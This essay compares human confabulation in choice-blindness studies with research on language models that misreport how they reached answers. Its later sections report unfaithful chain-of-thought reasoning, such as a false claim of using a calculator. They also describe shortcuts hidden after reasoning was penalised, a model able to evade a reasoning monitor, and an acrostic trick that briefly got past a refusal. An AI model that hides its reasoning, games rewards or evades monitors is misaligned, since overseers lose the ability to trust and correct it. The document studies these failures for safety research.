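People use their own movements, as well as their explanations, as evidence about themselves. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) had people choose a face by dragging a cursor to it. In some trials the program pulled the cursor to the wrong face but then showed them the one they had wanted. Vogel reports that people rejected it in 59 per cent of these trials, with high confidence. They were also much less likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. They seem to have reasoned that a movement to the wrong place couldn't have produced the face they wanted. This would usually be right, but here it led them to deny a real preference.

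### Mistaken reports or changed minds

People in these experiments may know their own minds better than the name "choice blindness" suggests. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, imagine Helena, who picks a blue dress over a grey one because it is brighter. The shop assistant packs the grey one by mistake. At home, Helena takes it for the dress she chose and tells her flatmate that it is more elegant. The usual interpretation, called choice error, is that she is wrong about what she chose and attributes to herself a preference she doesn't have. The alternative, choice change, is that finding the grey dress in her bag has made her prefer it. In that case she reports her new preference correctly and is wrong only in thinking she had it all along.

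They favour choice change for at least some of the experiments, following the philosopher Dominic Lopes. One reason is that we should believe sincere reports unless we have grounds for doubt, and an inconsistent choice a moment ago isn't enough, since people can change their minds. The other is that the new preference lasts. People who have defended the wrong face tend to pick it when they see the pair again, and the political attitudes were still different after a week.

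Both reasons concern what people prefer now, but the experimenter asked why they had made a choice, and many answered in the past tense ("I chose her because"). Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom (2008) found that people often remembered the switched picture as their own choice in a later memory test. Even if their preferences had changed, they were wrong about which picture they had chosen, and a reason for the new preference did not cause the old choice. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett accept that people are unaware of the change and its cause, so even on their interpretation the explanations aren't faithful.

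The political ratings suggest that people's attitudes moved only part of the way toward the answers they defended. On average, their next ratings were about halfway to those answers, and between a quarter and a third of the ratings were still on the original side of the midpoint. The person who praised a solemn woman's smile also still seemed to be describing an earlier preference. Choice error better describes such cases.

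An invented reason may become accurate over time. Suppose a woman who opposed state control of schools is led to believe she had supported it, and defends that answer by saying that funding would be fairer. This was not the reason for her original answer. But if the argument convinces her, and she supports the policy a week later because of it, fairer funding has become her real reason. Her explanation is then true of her present view because that view has changed, but it is still false as an account of her original answer.

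### Remembering the choice before seeing the picture

If people still have some memory of what they chose, better questioning might help them use it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. In two of each student's three switched trials, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, as in the original study. In the third, the photograph stayed face down on the table while the experimenter interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes.

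The interviewer took the student back to the moment when the two pictures appeared, asked what they had looked at first and what happened next, and repeatedly had them picture the faces again. The interviewer never asked why the student had chosen a face and never mentioned any features of either one. Students described comparing noses, mentally laying one face over the other like tracing paper, or imagining how each woman would respond to a greeting. They turned over the photograph only after giving these descriptions.

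Students detected 80 per cent of the switches after an interview and 33 per cent without one, even though the interview meant they had to remember the face for far longer. The 80 per cent includes switches that students mentioned only at the end of the experiment, in some cases after the experimenter had revealed the trick. Students noticed the switch immediately in 32 per cent of trials with an interview and 10 per cent of trials without one. Petitmengin and colleagues report 24 interview trials in one place and 25 in another, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

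The interviewer also did the card trick, and so knew which photographs had been switched. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the questions contained no hints about the faces, but a tone of voice or a pause could still have made students suspicious. Half an hour of questions about a single picture might also have raised suspicion. A second interviewer who didn't know about the switch could have settled this, but the researchers wanted to keep the original arrangement.

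If the result holds, most people who miss a switch have not lost the memory of their choice. Petitmengin and colleagues think these people don't look for it, because they trust the experimenter and can answer "why" by describing the photograph in front of them. In Langdon's terms, they make a checking error more than a knowledge error.

Petitmengin and colleagues also conclude that the students' long descriptions of how they chose are reliable, but this doesn't follow from better detection. A student can know exactly what she picked and still be mistaken about why, as the stocking shoppers were.

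The interview also came before students saw the wrong photograph, so it shows how to prevent a false account but not how to undo one. Someone who has already defended the wrong face has a second memory that competes with the memory of the original choice. Researchers could give the same interview after students have explained the wrong choice and see whether it restores the original preference or only strengthens the new one.

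### How far people resemble the maze agent

People in these experiments, like the agent, appear to rely on evidence they generate themselves. Strandberg and colleagues describe their results as a Bayesian revision in which an explanation adds further evidence to the answer on the screen. If the explanation exists only because of that answer, people who count it separately are using the same evidence twice, which is the agent's mistake.

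But an argument can contain information that the agent's word "left" did not. A person defending state control of schools may think of a good point she had never considered. That point can reasonably change her opinion of the policy, but it isn't evidence of which answer she gave ten minutes earlier. Some of the shift in attitude may therefore be ordinary learning, even though it began with a deception.

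The false stories also begin differently. The agent had no memory of a maze and made the first false claim itself, whereas the participants had a memory and the experimenter gave them a false record that they had good reason to trust. The agent became more certain each time it repeated a word, but longer explanations didn't move participants further, and part of their shift had worn off within a week. Because participants explained each false answer only once, the experiments can't show whether they would repair a contradictory first story as the agent did.

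The most important part of the comparison is whether people, like the agent, are swayed by hearing their own explanations. Researchers could test this by having people explain a false answer silently, aloud, or aloud with headphone noise masking their voice. If people work like the agent, those who hear themselves should shift the most. If silent explainers shift just as much, the arguments are enough to change their minds, and the simulation reproduces the shift through the wrong mechanism.

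## Language models that misreport how they reached an answer

In the choice-blindness experiments, researchers knew an explanation was false because they had switched the photographs, though they couldn't see how anyone had chosen a face. But researchers can record the internal activity of a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, while it answers a question. They can then ask it how it got the answer and compare its explanation with the recording.

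### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this comparison in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that newer ones have since replaced. They asked it to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9 tens.

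The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using millions of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 to see what the arithmetic features responded to, and traced how the features influenced one another in producing the answer 95.

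Haiku had used parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into one for totals near 92. (The labels are the researchers' approximations.) Another path found the exact last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed into a feature for that pair, which acted like an entry in a memorised addition table and activated a feature for totals ending in 5. The estimate near 92 and the last digit 5 together gave 95.

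A rough estimate is enough because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. Any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, so the first path can be off by almost 5 without making the answer wrong.

The model's report was partly right, since it did combine 6 and 9. But the researchers found no step where it carried the 1 or added the tens column. Someone adding the tens treats 59 as five tens and 61 as six, whereas a feature for numbers near 60 responds similarly to both.

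The second network imitates Haiku imperfectly, with an error of about 22 per cent, so the traced paths are only hypotheses about the model. To test them, the researchers intervened in Pearl's sense, by changing features and observing the effect. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the last-digit path shut down but the estimate of size remained, and the model confidently answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 would. When they suppressed the final 9, the answer was 91, though by the same logic it should have been 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

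These interventions show that the model handles the size and the last digit separately, but they don't rule out carrying, because the schoolbook method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. A sharper test would use last digits that add up to less than ten. If researchers replaced the feature for the final 9 with one for a final 0 and left the size estimate alone, the answer would have to end in 6. The schoolbook method would give 86, since there would be nothing to carry, while the parallel paths should give 96, the number ending in 6 that is closest to the size estimate of 92. Without that test, the best evidence against carrying is what the features respond to across the 10,000 sums.

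Haiku also uses the same addition features when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is always the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The model might have used one method for a sum presented on its own and another in conversation. The researchers checked by tracing the answer again in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation, and found the same features.

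### An explanation is a second computation

Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. During training, it can learn any internal method that produces the right total. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people describe carrying. Its explanation is like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who drew on a shared theory of why people choose stockings to explain their own choices.

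The explanation also comes from separate processing. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes it as a further pass through the model, conditioned on the answer the model has already given. This pass is not guaranteed to use the process that produced the answer.

If the model explains its answer using only the visible text, it can't tell whether it used the schoolbook method of carrying or the parallel paths, because both would produce 95. Its explanation then depends entirely on its prior, which should strongly favor carrying because the model learned from human text.

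We can express the missing evidence with a formula from Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*:

gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

Here C is the true cause, O is what the explainer can observe, H(C) is the uncertainty about the cause in bits, and I(O; C) is how much O reduces that uncertainty. An explainer who sees only "36 + 59" and "95" gets no information about which method produced the answer, so the gap is 1, and better reasoning can't close it. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had the same gap when it explained the shovel.

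Chacón Sartori also tested how well models explain the success or failure of their own actions. When the models tuned a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine, they could observe little of what determined the results. The share of their changes that worked was 31 percentage points higher than the share of their explanations that were right. They could observe more when they tuned the settings used to train another model, and there the explanations had the higher rate, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. Because the tasks also differ in other ways, the results only suggest that observability made the difference.

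P.S.'s surgeons had cut the route by which better evidence could have reached his speech, but a language model still has such a route. While it writes an explanation, it can access internal states from earlier in the conversation, including those from when it was adding. It may have the evidence available and not use it. Anthropic's researchers showed that the explanation was unfaithful, but they did not show how the model produced it because they traced only the answer.

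### What a transcript leaves open

Eftekharizadeh examined the origin of explanations in a case with a known cause. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert. After the model answered, Eftekharizadeh asked it why it had chosen that option.

Three models chose the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often when the expert named it than when there was no expert, but they rarely mentioned the expert in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh read the explanations that an automatic search had flagged and looked for others it had missed. The search had missed only eight of 8,464 explanations, seven of them because a length limit had cut the text short.

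Suppose the expert names option C, the model chooses C, and its explanation never mentions the expert. The model may have built its case for C without using the expert's opinion, or the opinion may have influenced the explanation, perhaps by making it sound more certain. The explanation could be word-for-word the same in both cases, so reading more transcripts won't show which happened.

An explanation can also mislead by mentioning something that didn't determine the answer. Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the expert 16.7 per cent of the time when the model had resisted the expert's answer, but only 3.1 per cent of the time when it had followed it.

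Eftekharizadeh's main test therefore intervenes on the model's internal activity. The answer stays fixed at C, so only the explanation can change. The test identifies the pattern of activity that distinguishes cases where the expert named C from cases where the expert named, say, D. It then erases that pattern, or replaces it with the pattern for D, at the point where the model gave its answer. The score compares how far this edit shifts the probabilities for the first word of the explanation with how far they shift when the expert's opinion is actually changed from C to D. A score of 1 would mean that the edit had the same effect as the real change.

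Almost any disturbance inside a model can change its words a little, so this score needs a control. Eftekharizadeh fits another pattern by the same procedure after scrambling the records of which option the expert named. Only the excess over this control counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of the real pattern − effect of the scrambled pattern

To pass, the real pattern must have a detectable effect, and the scrambled pattern must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

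| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's answer | Explanations that cite the expert | Result of the internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | No detectable effect |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | Score of 0.0028, mostly reproduced by the control |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | Score of about 0.0001, failed against the control |

The Llama-3.2-3B result shows why the choice of control matters. The pattern recorded the expert's choice very accurately (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but erasing the scrambled pattern produced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect of erasing the real one. Subtracting about 70 per cent from the real pattern's effect leaves less than a thousandth of the effect of actually changing the expert's opinion. A researcher whose only control was a random pattern with similar statistics would have concluded that the explanation used the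 expert's opinion, because erasing the real pattern had clearly more effect than erasing the random one.

Activity copied from another run's answering stage into the explaining stage disturbed the explanation whichever option the expert had named in that run. It moved the explanation by 0.194 when the expert opinion was the same in both runs and by 0.189 when it was different. Here too, the first result alone could mislead, because it looks like a reason passing from one stage to the other.

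A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one version of the test, but the edits to the real pattern were about three times as large as those to the scrambled one, which could explain why it passed. Eftekharizadeh reports this problem and concludes that causal access is "not established", rather than absent. The test edited only one place in each model, where the expert's opinion was easiest to read, and the explanation may draw on that opinion somewhere else. All four models are also tiny by current standards.

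Researchers could apply the same standard to the addition case. After Haiku has answered 95, they could alter the "near 92" features before it explains itself, then compare its explanation with those it gives after edits of the same size to a scrambled version of those features. If only the edit to the original features changed the explanation, the model would be using some trace of its method, even though it describes the method wrongly.

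### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this text can help cause the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input as it generates the rest. The text may still leave out other things that caused the answer.

Anthropic's researchers traced three pieces of written reasoning in Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and its features showed that it computed the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of calculation, only a guess.

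In the third case, the prompt suggested a final answer of 4 to a problem that required multiplying the same cosine by 5. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, but presented 0.8 as the cosine in a calculation that seemed to lead to 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. A suggested answer to the square-root problem had no such effect, and the model still reached the right result.

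Most researchers test written reasoning without looking inside the model, by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning could systematically omit a feature of the prompt that had determined the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers.

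When a model doesn't mention a hint, its written reasoning may still be more connected to its answer than the omission suggests. Exame also describes a July 2026 paper in which Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Haiku's cosine calculation shows how this can happen. The 0.8 led to the 4 in the written steps, so a test that altered the 0.8 might show that the reasoning mattered. The explanation was still unfaithful because it concealed that the 4 came first.

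Training can make models mention hints much more often. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint had influenced it. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, on tasks that rewarded following hints to wrong answers. The model acknowledged a hint's influence 8 per cent of the time before the first stage, 42 per cent after it, and as much as 94 per cent after the second. After both stages, 6 per cent of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88 per cent for a model trained without the first stage.

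Those figures would be more convincing with a check for false admissions, since a faithful explanation should also leave out a hint that made no difference. A model that attributed every answer to the hint would have a perfect admission rate, but its admissions would be as uninformative as P.S.'s chicken-shed answer, because they would be the same whether or not the hint had mattered.

Written reasoning can mislead another model that reads it. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor, checking records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI, which makes both models, did not say how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. The monitor may have accepted a plausible reason,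 as the radiologist accepted MG's story. In other studies, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

### Training the account instead of the behaviour

Developers can cause problems by penalising a model when its reasoning openly describes a shortcut, such as a way to score well without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of this from a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

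According to the report's figures, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

We can combine these figures if we assume that the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and left out 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving out 46. The number left out would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen by only a tenth. The much larger fall in vocabulary suggests that the model also became briefer or vaguer about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

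In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning text, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so penalizing that text probably caused the change in the original run. Anyone who judged the original run by the text alone would have thought the model was improving, but the penalty had changed the model's account of its behaviour without correcting the behaviour.

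Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning if it has a motive, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. That drop in performance is some reassurance, because a model that needs its written steps to solve a problem can't fill them with a cover story without doing worse.

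### How far a transformer resembles the maze agent

The word "confabulation" now describes patients, the maze agent and language models. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues conclude that people and language models both fill gaps with something coherent, but through fundamentally different mechanisms. The maze agent allows a more precise comparison because we know its mechanism completely.

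Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a series of positions, one for each word or part of a word. At each position, it passes a state up through a stack of layers, and each layer can use attention to read states from earlier positions. The top layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The model picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The layers form a hierarchy of sorts. In Haiku, the lowest features tend to represent particular words, the middle ones more abstract ideas, and the highest ones what to write next. But all the layers run at the same rate, once for each word, whereas the maze agent's slow level changes once per epoch.

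The higher layers also don't send predictions down, unlike the maze agent's slow level. In a transformer, a conclusion in a high layer can't change a lower layer at the same position. It can influence high layers at later positions through attention, but it reaches the lowest layers only after the model has written it as a word.

A transformer can still learn to do some of what a slow level does. When Haiku wrote rhyming verse, candidate words for the end of a line were active before it began the line. Those candidates could guide a whole sequence of words, much as the maze agent's slow states do. Haiku learned this ability in training, whereas Parr and Pezzulo built it into their agent's structure.

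Language models and the maze agent share only part of their mathematics of prediction. Training a language model reduces −ln P(next word | text so far), the surprise of the next word, and free energy is an upper bound on surprise. But the maze agent minimises free energy each time it forms a belief, while a transformer reduces surprise during training. When the transformer later answers a question, it runs its layers with fixed weights and has no separate step that fits a posterior to the evidence.

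### Choosing words and reading them back

The maze agent contradicted itself because it filled each gap in its sentence separately. A transformer builds a sentence from conditional probabilities:

P(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Each word a language model writes depends on all the words before it, as in the version of the four-story example where the agent revised its beliefs after each word. We should therefore expect a model with no record of its reasons to skip the contradictory first answer and produce a consistent false story, as Haiku did when it described carrying.

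A language model can condition on earlier words without having put them together. Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku a phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked it to join the initials and say how to make one. Haiku normally refuses such requests, but separate paths each contributed a letter, and no feature represented the whole word until the model had written it. Haiku started to comply, then refused at the beginning of its next sentence. The maze agent also recognized what its words implied only after producing them, but instead of correcting its course as Haiku did, it reworked a contradiction into a more convincing story.

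This return of output as input is the part of the agent's mechanism that carries over most directly to language models. People usually write "the reward is on the right" because they have some reason to think so. A model trained on their text learns to treat such a sentence as informative, and it may do the same when the sentence is its own guess. It would then count its own belief twice, as the agent did. A chat model's input marks which turns are its own, and further training on its own output may reduce the weight it gives that output, so experiments are needed to determine how much of this error remains in current models.

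Precision loosely corresponds to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. De Boer and colleagues compare temperature to dopamine, though they stress that dopamine has many other roles. A high temperature evens out the probabilities of the possible words by the same formula that weakened a link in the simulated lesions, with one divided by the temperature in place of ω. But the lesions acted between levels and so affected what the agent could remember, whereas temperature acts only on the final choice of word. It can damage the model's evidence about how it reached an answer only by adding an unlikely word to the text that the model then reads.

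### A model that can say it doesn't know

Unlike the maze agent, a language model can answer that it doesn't know. De Boer and colleagues think that language models have little built-in ability to monitor themselves, but Anthropic's researchers found a simple form of self-monitoring in Haiku. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names or topics switch them off. Haiku answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, it answered that it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, it named a sport for Batkin.

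This check depends partly on familiarity, so it can fail when the subject is familiar but the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The familiar name seems to have partly suppressed the features that would have made Haiku decline. Similarly, Schnider's patients admitted ignorance about a distant date but gave confident false answers about their present lives.

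The question about 36 + 59 may have got past the check in the same way. Haiku has a lot of information about how people add, so the question could activate its features for known answers even if the model had no information about its own method. Researchers could test this by suppressing those features while Haiku explains its sum. If it then answered that it didn't know how it had added the numbers, that would suggest that its information about arithmetic had kept it from giving that answer before.

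## What makes a language model revise its account of itself

A language model explaining its own behaviour could draw on the text of the conversation, which anyone can read, or on its internal activity while it was producing that text. Haiku could have got its story about carrying the 1 from the text alone. To test whether a model ever uses the internal evidence, a researcher can change the internal activity, keep the text the same, and see whether the model's account changes.

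### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives one of Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word it thinks of. Lindsey fills in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually replies, correctly, that it was an accident.

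The model could work this out by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with it. It could also look back at its own activity just before the answer and find no sign that it was about to say "bread". To separate these possibilities, Lindsey planted such a sign. The first step was to record the model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtract its average activity for 100 other words:

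bread pattern = activity for "bread" − average activity for other words

Lindsey then added a multiple of this pattern to the model's activity on the sentence about the painting. This technique, called concept injection, leaves the text of the conversation unchanged.

| Concept injected | Where | Does the model disown "bread" less often? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | No, it usually disowns the word |
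| Bread | On the sentence, before the answer | Yes |
| An unrelated concept | On the sentence, before the answer | Not to the same extent |
| Bread | On the later question about whether it was an accident | Not to the same extent |

Lindsey ran the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The test with an unrelated concept shows that Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't accept the word just because its activations have been disturbed. The late injection shows that the concept of bread has to be present before the word appears, not only while the model answers. The effect was strongest in layers slightly over halfway through the model, and larger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the older models Lindsey tested. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* announced the work in October 2025, and newer models have since superseded all of those tested.

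This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it shows that the model's answer depends partly on internal evidence. But the new evidence made the account less true, because the model now claimed as its own a word that Lindsey had written. The claim may still be partly right. If the injection left the model ready to say "bread", the model was right about its inclination, though wrong about where the word came from.

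When Opus 4.1 accepted a word as its own, it also explained why the word had come to mind, although nothing in the sentence had prompted it. In one example the explanation was plausible and the model stood by it, but in the "bread" example it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. The internal evidence seems to have influenced whether the model claimed the word, but the model made up the reason, much as people do when they explain a choice after the photographs have been switched.

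### Noticing that something is wrong

In another experiment, Lindsey tells the model that half of the trials will include an injected "thought", then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

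A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then realised that something was odd. It was reasonable for the model to treat the strange word as evidence, since the injection had caused it, but anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion.

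Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections and Llama 32 per cent, counting only coherent answers. Neither model gave a false alarm, but Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials and Llama in at most 13 per cent.

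Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. A model that could partly read the injected concept should make related mistakes, such as "river" for "ocean", but 75 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer, Qwen named the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald therefore attribute correct names mainly to the injection pushing the model towards that word as it answers, and they treat wrong names as confabulations.

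The controls also show that the detection is fragile. In one of the settings where Qwen did well, it also said that it felt as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and in 16 per cent of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Injection therefore makes the model more likely to say yes to strange questions. In that setting it said yes to the real question more often than to the absurd ones, which is the best evidence that it detected something. In many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

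*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the source of the signal inside Google's Gemma3-27B. It reports that some features promote the answer "No" by default, while others respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress the first group. This resembles Haiku's check for whether it can answer a question. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald.

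The ability to detect an injection seems to come from the later stages of training. Before then, Gemma claimed to detect one about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Later training also teaches models to refuse requests, and possibly to deny that they have thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

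We can measure the improvement in bits, as we did for P.S.'s explanations. If half the trials include an injection, the original model's answer provides 0.06 of a possible 1 bit of information about whether a given trial included one, because the model nearly always says no. The altered model's answer provides 0.28 bits. On these figures, the original model's "yes" is completely reliable, but its "no" provides almost no information about whether there was an injection.

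### The case for a simpler explanation

Sceptics accept most of these results but doubt that they show a model examining its own states. The bread pattern comes from a moment when the model is about to discuss bread, so it may represent both the concept and the expectation that bread would fit what comes next. A model that predicts human writing needs to track such expectations, because people often apologise or explain themselves after writing something out of place. On this view, the model disowns "bread" because the word was unexpected, and it stops doing so after the injection because the injection makes the word expected.

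Checking its own intentions and judging whether a word fits its context are similar tasks for a language model, which writes by predicting its own next word. Researchers could try to separate them by putting the odd word in the user's message, injecting the matching concept just before it, and asking the model whether the user meant to write it. If the injection made the model as likely to say yes as when the word is in its own reply, the model would be judging whether words fit their context rather than checking its own intentions.

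The detection test has a similar weakness, since saying "yes" gives the model a natural way to start talking about the injected concept. Lindsey therefore tried a version in which the model could talk about any concept if it had detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections in 50 trials, so having a way to bring up the concept is probably not the main reason it says "yes".

Another researcher avoids the yes-or-no question by injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A general tendency to say yes can't help, and guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The researcher reports that accuracy increases with model size. This is better evidence that models can use information about where the disturbance occurred, but the injection might draw attention to a sentence and make its number a more likely answer to any question. One could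 check this by injecting the concept in the same way and asking which sentence is the most interesting. If the models picked the altered sentence just as often, their accuracy on the original question could be explained without assuming that they detected the injection.

### Telling a model the right answer

Lindsey's experiment changed the model's internal activity but not the text. People who ask a model to explain a mistake instead add new text to the conversation. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models this way, using three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. The models had to match each answer to its writer and say how confident they were.

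In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages, whether or not the model had been right, and asked the model why it had made its choices. The table shows accuracy and confidence in the sessions where the models saw the answers without any information about their source. The last column covers all 603 explanations.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
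|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-criticism. For example, it wrote that it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. It was also the least accurate and most confident model. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not track the quality of its judgement.

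The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because a model that makes more errors has more to admit. It made at least one error in 39 of its 42 sessions without source information, compared with 3 of 36 for Claude Fable 5. But Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o also made errors in more than 80 per cent of such sessions and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. DeepSeek, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o judged about equally badly but explained themselves very differently, which supports Lee's conclusion better than the contrast between DeepSeek and the most accurate model. The evidence is still limited to three texts and a count of one word stem, which doesn't distinguish good diagnoses from bad ones.

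DeepSeek's explanation may be true, but any careful reader could have suggested that DeepSeek had relied on stereotypes, because the conversation already contained the three answers, DeepSeek's choices and the correct ages. Lee could test whether the hockey tickets influenced DeepSeek's choice by replacing them with opera tickets in a new session and seeing whether the match changes.

The study also can't show whether explaining an error helps a model avoid it, because each session ended after the explanation and the next began with no memory of it. Lee suggests showing the model the same answers again in a different order within the same session. A model could pass that test by remembering the ages it had just seen, so answers from new writers would be a better test. When Lee told the models beforehand that writers may adapt their style to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from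 63 to 84 per cent, but DeepSeek's did not improve. ED, the patient who said that she couldn't get out of bed but still thought she could, similarly accepted a correction without using it in her judgments.

### Training models to report their own computations

Developers could try to close this gap by training models on questions about themselves that researchers can already answer. Lindsey describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), a machine version of the test with rents and commuting times. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights, then asked the models how much each factor mattered. The models reported the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate.

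The weights were random, so a model couldn't have inferred them from a shared theory of how people choose. It also hadn't observed its own choices, so its report must have depended on something that training had changed inside it.

A language model may accurately report why it made a choice without representing its own decision process. Suppose it has learned that this assistant cares about high ceilings. That one fact could produce both its choices of flats and its description of those choices, just as the maze agent's slow states predicted both its moves and its words. The report would then be faithful because it would name a cause of the choices, even though the model had never examined how it chose.

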